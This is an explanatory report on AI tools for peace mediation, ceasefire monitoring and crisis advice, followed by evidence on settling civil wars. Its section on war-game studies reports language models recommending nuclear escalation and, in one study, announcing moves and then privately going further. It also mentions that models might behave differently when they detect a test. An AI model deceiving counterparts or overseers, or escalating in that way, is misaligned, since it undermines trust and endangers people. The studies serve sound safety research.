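The Habermas Machine's method resembles the diplomacy at Camp David in 1978, when President Carter's team wrote a single draft agreement, took it separately to the Israeli and Egyptian leaders, and revised it more than 20 times. An AI could do that drafting in an afternoon. But the United States also gave both countries large amounts of aid and helped build air bases to replace those Israel gave up in Sinai, whereas an AI mediator has no money or troops of its own to offer.

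The British participants also had little reason to lie. The system predicts what people will accept from what they write, and armed rivals have strong reason to exaggerate. In the running example, where the bargaining range is 50–70, suppose A tells the mediator that it needs at least 68, and B says it needs at least 38. These demands add up to 106, so a system that treated both claims as true would find no possible deal. A better language model wouldn't solve this, because the parties could still exaggerate.

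Nobody in the experiment had to carry out the group's statement, either. People give up nothing by endorsing a paragraph on the voting age, but a government that withdraws from a hill may not get it back. Negotiators also have to persuade their army, their voters and sometimes an absent president to accept the terms. The experiment is good evidence that AI can write a text that people with different views will accept, but it provides very little evidence about whether enemies would keep to one.

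### The Ukraine peace simulator

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, built an AI tool for drafting peace agreements between Ukraine and Russia. The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* reports that the tool, called the Ukraine–Russia Peace Agreement Simulator, draws on 374 peace agreements and ceasefires. It also uses media analyses, a questionnaire for specialists, and data from 45 experts who had played the parties in a strategy game called Hetman's Shadow. Users enter the outcomes they want, and the AI writes a draft agreement and scores how acceptable each part would be to Russia, Ukraine, the United States and Europe.

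The public can use a simpler version, which offers 20 possible terms, including Ukraine giving up its ambition to join NATO, Russia keeping all the territory it occupies, and trials for war crimes. According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, specialists and people close to the negotiations gave every term two scores from 0 to 10 for each of the four parties, one for how well the term would satisfy that party and one for how willing the party would be to bargain over it. As a user adds terms, a chart compares each party's overall satisfaction with a minimum below which the party would probably walk out. That minimum plays the same role as the 50 that A expects from war in the running example.

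An overall score can hide a deal-breaker. A government that rates three terms 8, 8 and 0 has an average above 5 but may still walk out over the third. The scores for Russia are outsiders' guesses about what the Kremlin would accept, and Russia has good reason to mislead them.

The archive of past peace agreements is less helpful than its size suggests, because most agreements of recent decades were meant to end wars within countries, and few involved a nuclear power that had invaded its neighbour. In an earlier CSIS study, *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers gave a language model 333 agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about Ukraine, which it searched for relevant passages before answering. It correctly identified territory and security guarantees as the main issues, but these were already obvious to diplomats. Its most ambitious draft included a mutual defence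 pact between Ukraine and Russia. When the researchers asked for a version that better suited Ukraine, the new draft kept the country "nonaligned" but free to join NATO. Newer models would probably avoid such an obvious contradiction.

CSIS has published no test of the simulator against real outcomes, but it has compared its experts' answers with an AI model's. In *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, a small OpenAI model played the national leaders and answered each survey question 1,000 times. Both sets of answers ruled out NATO membership for now, but the model's answers showed Russia as much less flexible about Ukraine rebuilding its arms industry than the experts' did. Repeating the questions evens out random variation, but it can't correct errors in how the model represents Russia. Agreement between the model and the experts is weak evidence that either is right, since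 both rely on much of the same public reporting.

In November 2025, CSIS's *Will Trump’s Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* applied the scores to the plan and predicted that limits on Ukraine's army and recognition of Russia's conquests were the terms most likely to make it fail. A year later there is still no settlement, which fits the prediction, but many observers expected the same without using a simulator.

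A fairer test would give the AI only what negotiators knew before a past agreement and ask it to predict the terms. The agreement would have to be newer than the model's training data, because a model trained on accounts of the 1995 Dayton agreement on Bosnia may reproduce its terms instead of predicting them. Few such agreements are reached each year, so collecting enough for a convincing test would take a while.

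### Negotiators who use AI for their own side

According to The Economist, CSIS gave its full model to Ukrainian, American and European negotiators but not to Russian ones. The model is therefore closer to an advisory tool for one side than to a mediator. Russia has its own models.

Kirill Dmitriev, one of Vladimir Putin's main envoys to the United States, described this use of AI at a Moscow conference in late November 2026. He said a negotiator could have AI sketch an agreement and then ask, "How can we make this agreement better reflect Russia’s position", according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. He added that people must check the results every time. It isn't clear whether he was describing his own practice. *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that he uses AI on the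 Ukraine agreement itself, but Defence24 and the Romanian outlet Gândul report that he did not say so.

The talks had resumed that month after a nine-month break. A year earlier, Reuters had reported that Trump's 28-point plan was based on a Russian text, so it matters who writes the first draft and how well they write it.

Diplomats can legitimately use AI to prepare well. If AI helps A get 65 instead of 55 in the running example, B is worse off, but the two still avoid a war. The danger is that AI leads A to demand 75, which B would rather fight than accept. Dmitriev's question would be more useful for peace if it were followed by one about which terms the other side could accept and defend at home.

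### Watching a ceasefire

Most ceasefires suffer minor violations within 10 days, and larger breakdowns tend to come after 65 to 193 days, according to CSIS's October 2025 analysis. Outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence but not small clashes.

AI can help ceasefire monitors review far more material than they could alone. Software compares satellite or drone images taken at different times, flags new craters or guns that have moved, and checks these changes against other reports. A person then decides whether a violation took place. The Living Library, a digest of articles on technology and government, mentions that the company Hala Systems has used satellite images and other data to monitor ceasefires in Yemen and Ukraine. Public accounts don't make clear whether this reduced violations.

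Detecting violations only helps if the side that cheats faces a penalty. Suppose A would gain 20 by secretly moving its artillery forward, and an outside power would impose a penalty worth 50 if it found out. A will obey if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 40%, so better monitoring could deter it. If the penalty is only 15, A will cheat even if it is certain to be caught.

Eastern Ukraine before 2022 was closer to the second case. International monitors there used cameras and drones as well as patrols, and recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017, but they had no power to punish them. Sensors worked much better in Sinai after 1975, where American civilians used them to watch the mountain passes between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. Both governments wanted the truce to last and needed American support.

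### Bias, leaks and false agreement

More than 45 mediators and technology experts discussed these tools at a workshop that CSIS held with the Doha Forum. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report in *AI and the Future of Mediation* that the participants worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation.

Misrepresentation can start with the data. Reports from war zones are incomplete and full of propaganda, and about 2.7 billion people are offline, so a summary of public opinion may leave out the villages where the fighting is. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told TBIJ that language models make things up and can't reveal what people think and feel, and that people trust automated tools too much. These are strong objections to asking an AI to imagine what Yemenis want, but weaker ones to the digital dialogues, where real people write the answers and vote on them. Organisers can also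 weight groups equally, as Konya and colleagues did, and phone or visit people who have no internet.

Bias is harder to remove from drafting tools. Benjamin Jensen, who runs the CSIS project, told NPR that software carries the biases of the people who write it (WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*). When the first terms were bad for Ukraine, CSIS's researchers corrected them by asking for new ones. That makes sense for advisers to Ukraine's allies, but a mediator who did the same would lose Russia's trust.

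Leaks could do more damage than bias. Suppose A privately tells a mediator that it would accept 52, and the mediator types this into a commercial AI service that B's spies have penetrated. B, which might have offered 60, now offers 52. The two may still make peace, but A will not confide in that mediator again. Mediators can reduce the risk by running a model on their own computers, as some researchers already do with sensitive discussions. Atalan and colleagues recommend secure systems, training and tests designed for mediation, and suggest starting with a small trial of a tool for exploring scenarios. CMI (2025) has also helped organise work on a code of conduct. But a code won't stop hackers, and a small mediation charity will struggle to protect its computers from a government.

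False agreement is a particular danger when AI plays the parties. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups appear to agree more than the real ones did. A mediator who rehearsed with simulated enemies might therefore expect the negotiation to be easier than it is. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a related objection, that a system built to maximise consensus may work against real deliberation. In a peace process, such a system might first drop the victims' demand for trials from the draft, because that demand divides the parties most. In the Habermas Machine's revised statements, however, minority views had a weight of about 36%, although they made up 29% of opinions on average.

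Human diplomats produce false agreement too, sometimes on purpose. After the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in the war. The French text can mean all the territories, and governments have argued about the difference ever since. AI might be useful for checking drafts for this problem. Before anyone signs, a mediator could ask each side separately what the draft would require it to do in the first week, and have an AI compare the answers.

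## Do AI advisers favour settlement or escalation?

In war games, AI models have often recommended escalation, but many of those games rewarded it. Small changes to a model's goal, its deadline or even the language it reasons in can make its advice much more peaceful or violent, so it is hard to predict what AI would advise a government in a real crisis. A leader in a crisis may be asking whether to negotiate at all, a question that anyone using AI to draft peace terms has already answered.

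### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The models played the leaders of two invented countries that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

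Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assesses the crisis and how far it can trust its opponent.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may be different.
4. Both actions take effect at once, so neither side can wait to see what the other does.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each action but not the number Payne used to rank it. Any action at or above the level of a nuclear warning had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more violent. Only the side that had the accident knew it wasn't deliberate.

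In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side crossed what Payne counts as the threshold of nuclear use.

| Model | Crossed the nuclear threshold | Reached all-out nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | Never | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | Once, by choice | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Twice, both by accident | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

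GPT-5.2 changed the most when it had a deadline. It crossed the nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline but rarely in games without one, where it lost every game against the other models. In one 20-turn game, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on turn 19, which an accident turned into all-out war.

The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 27% of the time. The threats may still have had some effect, because opponents might have de-escalated even less often without them. The models also learned to deceive. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in 60–70% of its more serious moves it went further than it had said it would.

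Eight of the 30 actions were conciliatory, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

### How the rules rewarded escalation

On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory, and it gains more if the gap between the two actions is larger. Suppose A proposes a ceasefire, which Payne ranks at −15, while B shells A's border, which ranks at 60. B gains territory, and would have gained more if A had offered to withdraw. If both propose a ceasefire, the game continues, because the rules include no way to end it by agreement. It ends when one side gains enough territory or surrenders, when both launch all-out nuclear war, or when time runs out.

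In the game, territory stands for everything in dispute, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Fighting wears down both armies but doesn't reduce the territory at stake, so there is no real bargaining range. In the running example, if war did A and B no harm, the range would shrink from 50–70 to a single point, 60, and no deal could leave both better off than fighting.

The wording also made conciliation unattractive. Of the eight conciliatory options, six were withdrawals, concessions or surrender, one was a symbolic gesture of restraint and one proposed a ceasefire. None offered a trade. In one scenario, leaders were told that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that whoever struck first would probably survive.

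The absence of concessions is thus weak evidence that AI would reject a good deal, but better evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. A cautious leader could still have given up territory to avoid a nuclear war, as GPT-5.2 usually did when it had no deadline.

The count of nuclear use may be slightly too high because it includes every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are only threats to destroy cities. Models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if none of those games included an actual strike, the total would be 17 of 21. Accidents also pushed the games toward escalation, since they only made actions more violent. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions this part of the design. In a real crisis, a missile can also fail to launch, or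 an officer can refuse an order.

Payne's games also can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story that came with it, because the scenarios with deadlines included the ones about a feared first strike and the destruction of the government. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests deadlines more cleanly. Two models repeatedly chose whether to attack each other, and an attack ended the game. War broke out in 65% of games when the models didn't know how long the game could last, and in all of them when they knew the limit was ten rounds. Standard game theory predicts this, because restraint in the last round earns no future reward, so each side expects an attack then and tries to strike earlier.

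Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and all three companies have since released newer models. The study is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting what a current model would recommend.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for advice instead of running a contest. The researchers work at CSIS, which built the Ukraine peace simulator, and at the company Scale AI. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, varied the country being advised and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it records only what each model chooses and how consistently.

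| Subject | Scenarios | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation in a crisis | 76 | No escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force | Models chose nuclear threats or use in 8–23% of answers |
| Arms control | 25 | Cooperate or not | Models refused in 41–72% of answers |
| Another state's nuclear programme | 25 | No, moderate or strong intervention | Every model mostly chose moderate intervention |
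| Building nuclear weapons | 25 | Build them or not | Models chose not to in at least 99% of answers |

Almost all the nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of answers, and Claude never did. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the contrast with Payne's results isn't only due to different models.

Part of the difference is that a game contains many decisions. Payne's had about 31 each on average, counting both sides. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. So even if bad advice is rare, it can be likely to occur at least once in a long crisis. But this explains only about half of Payne's figure, and the rules and scenarios probably account for much of the rest.

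The arms control results may understate the models' support for settlement. Google's Gemini refused to cooperate in 69% of answers, although it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Many of the earlier refusals may therefore have come from models that would have accepted a treaty with inspections or matching cuts, which most real arms treaties include.

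The advice also varied between runs. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option, such as threatening nuclear war, in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The models' advice also depended on the country. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In the follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The benchmark has no answers from human experts, so it can't show whether the models are more warlike than the officials they would advise.

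### Does the escalation come from the models or the games?

In earlier war games for *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues note that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

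Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame AI models' tendency to escalate on the texts they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Far fewer texts discuss how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war early. They add that games between AI models provide evidence about AI, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

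League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI models escalate because of the games used to test them. At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they had AI models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models set their own goals and could propose any move, instead of picking from a list. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned into a nuclear war only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

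They ran each version just a few times, so this is suggestive at best. Both explanations are probably partly right. The training texts didn't change between League and Dawson's games, so they can't be the full explanation. But different models also behave differently in the same scenario. In Payne's test of an alliance under pressure, Claude and Gemini escalated as far as threatening cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without doing more than warn that they were considering nuclear weapons.

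League and Dawson's result is worrying for governments even if the models aren't to blame, because "Resolve this dispute on our terms" is the kind of instruction a leader might give. They also noticed that in a set of Napoleonic games, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. An adviser that repeats history could be dangerous in a crisis with no close precedent.

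### Can instructions make the advice more peaceful?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' war game with a few changes. Asking the model to write private notes on how to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%, so telling a model about the danger seems to help much less than having it plan how to de-escalate.

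The study used only one small model and ran each version ten times. The simulated countries still became more hostile over the 14 days. The score also doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country could score well by giving in to every demand, which no government would accept from an adviser.

Letting the models in Chupilkin's game exchange non-binding messages also reduced the share of games that ended in war, from 65% to 42.5%. This is modest support for maintaining communication between governments that use AI advisers. But the models had no dispute to settle, so peace meant only that neither side attacked.

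Language can have an even larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models to help a country win against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models recommended launching in most runs in every language. The game made a launch the surest way to win, so these rates are a poor guide to real crises, but they show how much a model's advice can change when only the language changes.

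In the same study, Claude recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English when its side was already winning. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. A ministry that adds a similar instruction to check its AI's reasoning could unknowingly make the AI much more likely to recommend a launch.

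There is less evidence on how training affects escalation. The model that escalated most in Rivera and colleagues' games was the only one that developers had not trained with human feedback, but a single model is weak evidence. Payne suspects that such training made GPT-5.2 cautious until a deadline made defeat look certain. Outsiders can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training.

All these experiments measured violence, not agreements. Researchers appear not to have published any test of how often the two sides reach a deal when officials review AI advice during a crisis.

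### How advice becomes a decision

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI can influence a decision before it reaches a leader. If staff use AI to prepare three options for a president, and all three are attacks, the president still makes the final choice but may never consider an offer to settle.

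AI can also shorten the time available for diplomacy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US military used a system called Maven in its war against Iran. Maven helps to find targets and doesn't advise on whether to fight. It reportedly got targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. If one side can strike within minutes, the other may think it has to act before the two can talk over a hotline.

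People reject some of the advice machines give them, at least in simple tasks. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds. The cadets then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answers. When the AI was wrong on the easier images, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education.

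This is encouraging about blind trust, but both groups far more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which happened in about 45% of the trials that the researchers analysed. Kahn and colleagues recall that when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode the system. A leader could likewise override an AI that correctly advised waiting.

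The experiment can't show how leaders would use strategic advice. The cadets could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, but a president has nothing similar for checking whether an enemy is bluffing. Leaders may find it harder to notice bad advice about a rival's intentions, and easier to accept advice that supports what they already want to do.

Two governments may also rely on similar models. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so asking it a thousand times won't reveal them. If both governments get the same wrong forecast of a war, they can still find a deal, because they agree on the odds. But if the model overstates the chances of whichever government is asking, both will be overconfident, and together they may demand more than there is to divide.

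Payne's games between copies of the same model don't show whether similar advisers make peace more likely. Two copies of Claude fought to a decisive result in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played to the 40-turn limit. But each pair played only one game, and the two games used different scenarios.

### What a government should test first

A government should first test whether an AI adviser can recognise a good deal. A simulated dispute can have clearly wrong answers, unlike the benchmark's questions. In the running example, war is worth 50 to A, so an adviser to A should favour an offer of 55 over war but not an offer of 40. An adviser that always recommends peace or always recommends war would fail this test. The simulation should let the two sides make offers, attach conditions and end the crisis by agreement.

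| What to vary | What would count as a warning |
|---|---|
| The goal, such as "win" or "protect the country at the lowest cost" | The advice switches from talks to attack because of one phrase |
| The deadline | The adviser recommends a desperate attack as time runs out |
| The language, the wording and the number of times staff ask | The same facts lead to different advice |
| The names of the countries | The advice changes in ways their policies can't explain |
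| The opponent, including a copy of the same model | Some pairs fight over disputes that others settle |
| The accuracy of the advice that officials see | They follow bad advice or reject good advice |

These tests need many different crises. An adviser that wrongly recommended an attack in 1% of crises would have about a 5% chance of making no such mistake in 300 of them. Repeating one crisis 300 times would reveal much less, because it would test the same bias each time. The government should test the complete system that its staff will use, including its instructions and documents, and repeat the tests after every update. Some of the crises should look like ordinary work, in case the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

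The most important test compares experienced officials who use an AI adviser with experienced officials who don't. Both groups should face the same crises, under the same time pressure, against opponents who sometimes lie. If officials settle 60% of the disputes on their own but only 50% with the adviser, the government shouldn't use it in a crisis, even if it never recommends a nuclear strike.

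## What works between governments and groups within a country?

The best-supported way to settle a civil war is for outsiders to protect the side that disarms. Groups can also press their demands without war, through protests, strikes and boycotts, though researchers disagree about how well this works. Automation may make these campaigns less effective, because they often succeed when soldiers and police refuse orders, and a ruler with robotic forces would need fewer of both.

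### Why disarming is so dangerous

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) reports that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with only about 20% of civil wars. Yet 17 of the 41 civil wars in the data had formal negotiations, and almost all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire.

After a war between states, each army can go home and guard its own border. A country that ends a civil war usually needs a single army, so the rebels must eventually hand in their weapons or join their old enemies' ranks, and they must do so before there is a police force or court that both sides trust. This is an extreme commitment problem, because rebels who keep the agreement lose their means of enforcing it.

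In the running example, let A be the government and B the rebels. War is worth 30 to the rebels, and the government offers them a deal worth 40. But once they disarm, the government could massacre them, which they count as a loss of 200. If they think there is even a 5% chance of this, the deal is worth only 28 to them (95% of 40, minus 5% of 200), and they keep fighting. Walter similarly argues that a disarmament plan that is 95% safe may look fine on paper but not to the people who have to disarm. Disarming in stages only delays the moment when the rebels can no longer defend themselves.

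### What outside guarantees have achieved

Walter's solution is for a third party to guarantee the two sides' safety while they carry out the agreement. The guarantor needs its own reasons to care about the country, enough force to punish a side that cheats, and some visible sign that it would use that force. Walter classifies a public promise to intervene as a weak guarantee, at least 500 soldiers in the country as a moderate one, and at least 10,000 as a strong one.

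All six guaranteed settlements lasted at least five years. Only 2 of the 35 wars without a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement, but this comparison overstates the effect of guarantees, because in 24 of those wars the two sides never negotiated. The difference is still large among wars with negotiations, where settlements succeeded in 6 of 6 with a guarantee and 2 of 11 without one. The two that succeeded without a guarantee, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, also fit the theory, since the rivals there had no organised armies of their own to disband.

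Six cases are few, however, and some are debatable. Walter counts Lebanon in 1976 as a success, with about 30,000 Syrian troops as the guarantee, but historians usually date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's 1972 settlement lasted 11 years before the government dismantled the south's self-rule and the war resumed. Outsiders may also prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to hold.

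*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether a guarantee has to involve force. El Salvador's war ended in 1992 with UN observers and police but no foreign combat troops, and it has not resumed.

Power-sharing can partly replace an outside guarantor. Under it, former enemies agree to share political office, territory, the army or the economy. Walter found that weak outside guarantees were enough when the agreement left each side with a lot of power. In Sudan the guarantee was little more than a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, but the treaty had detailed federal provisions.

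Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 negotiated settlements from 1945 to 1998 and found that peace was more likely to last when an agreement shared power in more of these four ways. *Mediated War and Civil War* summarises their results more cautiously, saying that power-sharing may lengthen peace if the parties carry it out. Enemies who agree to share all four kinds of power may have distrusted each other less to begin with.

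### Zimbabwe's guarantee and its limits

Zimbabwe, then called Rhodesia, shows what a guarantee can protect and for how long. By 1979 two guerrilla armies had been fighting its white-controlled security forces for years. Robert Mugabe, who led one of them, said in 1977 that he would rather control the army and let the white leader, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than the reverse.

Under the Lancaster House Agreement of December 1979, roughly 20,000 guerrillas gathered at known assembly points, where the Rhodesian air force could easily have bombed them. They kept their weapons, and Britain and four other Commonwealth countries stationed fewer than 2,000 soldiers among them. These soldiers were too few to defeat a Rhodesian attack, but an attack would have killed British troops and probably brought Britain into the war. The guerrilla leader Robert Mugabe later called the soldiers'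 presence "really vital".

Both sides broke the rules. Thousands of guerrillas stayed outside the camps, and many of them intimidated voters. The British governor let Rhodesian forces leave their bases to keep order, which Mugabe considered a breach. But neither side returned to war, and in February 1980 Mugabe's party won 57 of the 100 seats in parliament. The Commonwealth force left within weeks, and British instructors helped merge the three armies into one.

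The agreement reserved 20 seats for the white minority for at least seven years, and Mugabe's government abolished them in 1987. In a worse failure, from 1983 an army brigade loyal to Mugabe killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where the other guerrilla leader, Joshua Nkomo, had most of his support. The guarantee had never covered these people, and the guarantor had left by then. Walter counts Zimbabwe as a success, which is fair for the war between the guerrillas and the white government.

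In Northern Ireland, by contrast, the 1998 Good Friday Agreement let the political allies of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) join a power-sharing government before the IRA had disarmed. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. It avoided the dangerous period that Walter describes, but its weapons made its unionist rivals so distrustful that the government repeatedly collapsed.

### Do peacekeepers keep the peace?

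Caplan (2017) reports in *Why Peace Endures* that 59 of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 relapsed into violent conflict. By one estimate, about 40% relapse within ten years.

Comparing countries that received peacekeepers with countries that didn't can make peacekeeping look less effective than it is, because peacekeepers tend to go to the hard cases. Suppose that hard cases have a 60% risk of another war, which peacekeepers cut to 30%, and that easy cases have a 20% risk and receive no peacekeepers. War would return in 30% of the countries with peacekeepers and 20% of those without, so peacekeepers would appear to do harm.

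Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, examined where peacekeepers go and then allowed for how difficult each case was. In civil conflicts from 1944 to 1997, peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than 55%. If the risk over ten years would otherwise be 40%, a reduction of that size would bring it to about 20%. Craig (2007), in *Pay for Peace*, reports that Fortna later estimated a reduction of 50–80% over five years for UN missions since the end of the Cold War.

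This method can only allow for differences that researchers can measure. Most missions need the consent of the warring parties, who may already want peace for reasons that don't appear in the data. Missions also need the Security Council's approval, which rules them out for wars such as Russia's in Chechnya. Even so, many other studies have had similar results. A review of them by Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Fortna, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), concludes that researchers should now ask how and when peacekeeping works instead of whether it does. Ratner, who summarises the review, adds that violence against civilians also falls, often substantially.

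The military strategist Edward Luttwak objects that peacekeepers prolong conflicts by stopping one side from winning. Victory may produce a more stable peace than a negotiated settlement, but the political scientist Roy Licklider found in 1995 that in ethnic and religious wars it was also more likely to lead to genocide.

Robots could help peacekeepers watch a ceasefire line, but they would probably be a poor substitute for the British soldiers in Zimbabwe's assembly points. A government comes under more pressure to respond when its soldiers are killed than when it loses robots it can replace.

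### Pressing a conflict without weapons

Non-violent resistance puts pressure on a government through strikes, boycotts, protests and refusal to cooperate. It can be highly disruptive, but it doesn't threaten to kill the ruler's supporters, so they may find it easier to make concessions. The campaigners also have no army to give up afterwards, but they face a milder version of the rebels' problem, because a ruler may break promises once the crowds have gone home.

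*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Almost all aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. The study counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019 and shortened the limit to one year.

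| Campaigns | Non-violent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth blames the recent fall mainly on changes in the campaigns. In the 1990s the average non-violent campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, but since 2010 the average has been only 1.3%. Social media helps organisers gather a crowd quickly, but many now do so before building an organisation that can plan a long strike or negotiate. More than half of the recent campaigns also had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and the violence gives governments an excuse for a crackdown.

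Governments have also learned to undermine movements, for example by infiltrating them and provoking them into violence. Chenoweth gives this less weight than lower turnout, but the two explanations are hard to separate, since surveillance and fear of arrest could be one reason fewer people turn out.

Non-violence can also fail to prevent a war. In Syria in 2011 the government answered peaceful protests with military force, and a long civil war followed.

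### How solid are the success rates?

Failed peaceful movements are easy to miss because those that a government crushes early may leave hardly any record, unlike crushed rebellions, which leave battlefields and bodies. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this problem and asked specialists to look for missing cases.

*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) tested how adding failed non-violent campaigns would affect the main result of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. The book's most detailed statistical models cover only 134 campaigns. Of these, 29 of 50 non-violent campaigns succeeded (58%), compared with 23 of 84 violent ones (27%). Adding one failed non-violent campaign would hardly change that gap, but on average it was enough that the models, after allowing for other differences between the campaigns, could no longer rule out chance by the book's standard.

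Alexei Anisin criticises dividing campaigns into violent and non-violent, because many supposedly peaceful ones included riots or fights with the police. After sorting the campaigns into four groups, Anisin found that those with some unarmed violence did better than the original study suggests. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, reply that Anisin's categories are doubtful. For example, Anisin lists Madagascar's campaign of the early 1990s as one of unarmed violence, but news reports mention stone-throwing at only 2% of its 147 events.

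Onken and colleagues also describe a more basic problem with this method of comparison, which is that movements choose their own tactics. A movement with mass support can hold large protests, while one with little support may see armed struggle as its only option. Popular support could then explain both why a movement chose peaceful methods and why it succeeded.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) found that Chenoweth and Stephan had misreported some results in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), and that reasonable changes to the book's models weakened others. Crabtree and Holbein conclude that the data don't show a strong general advantage for non-violence, but they don't claim that non-violence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables for the book in April 2026. In August they replied with a paper and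 called the evidence "surprisingly strong" in its title, as listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*.

The claim that choosing peaceful methods doubles a movement's chances therefore seems too strong. But even if peaceful and violent methods were equally effective, peaceful ones would usually be the better choice for a group pressing its demands, because they avoid a war. They seem to be the better choice for minorities too. *Resistance is not futile* (2026) finds that campaigns made up only of excluded ethnic groups succeed less often than those of privileged groups, but excluded groups have still done better with peaceful methods than with violent ones.

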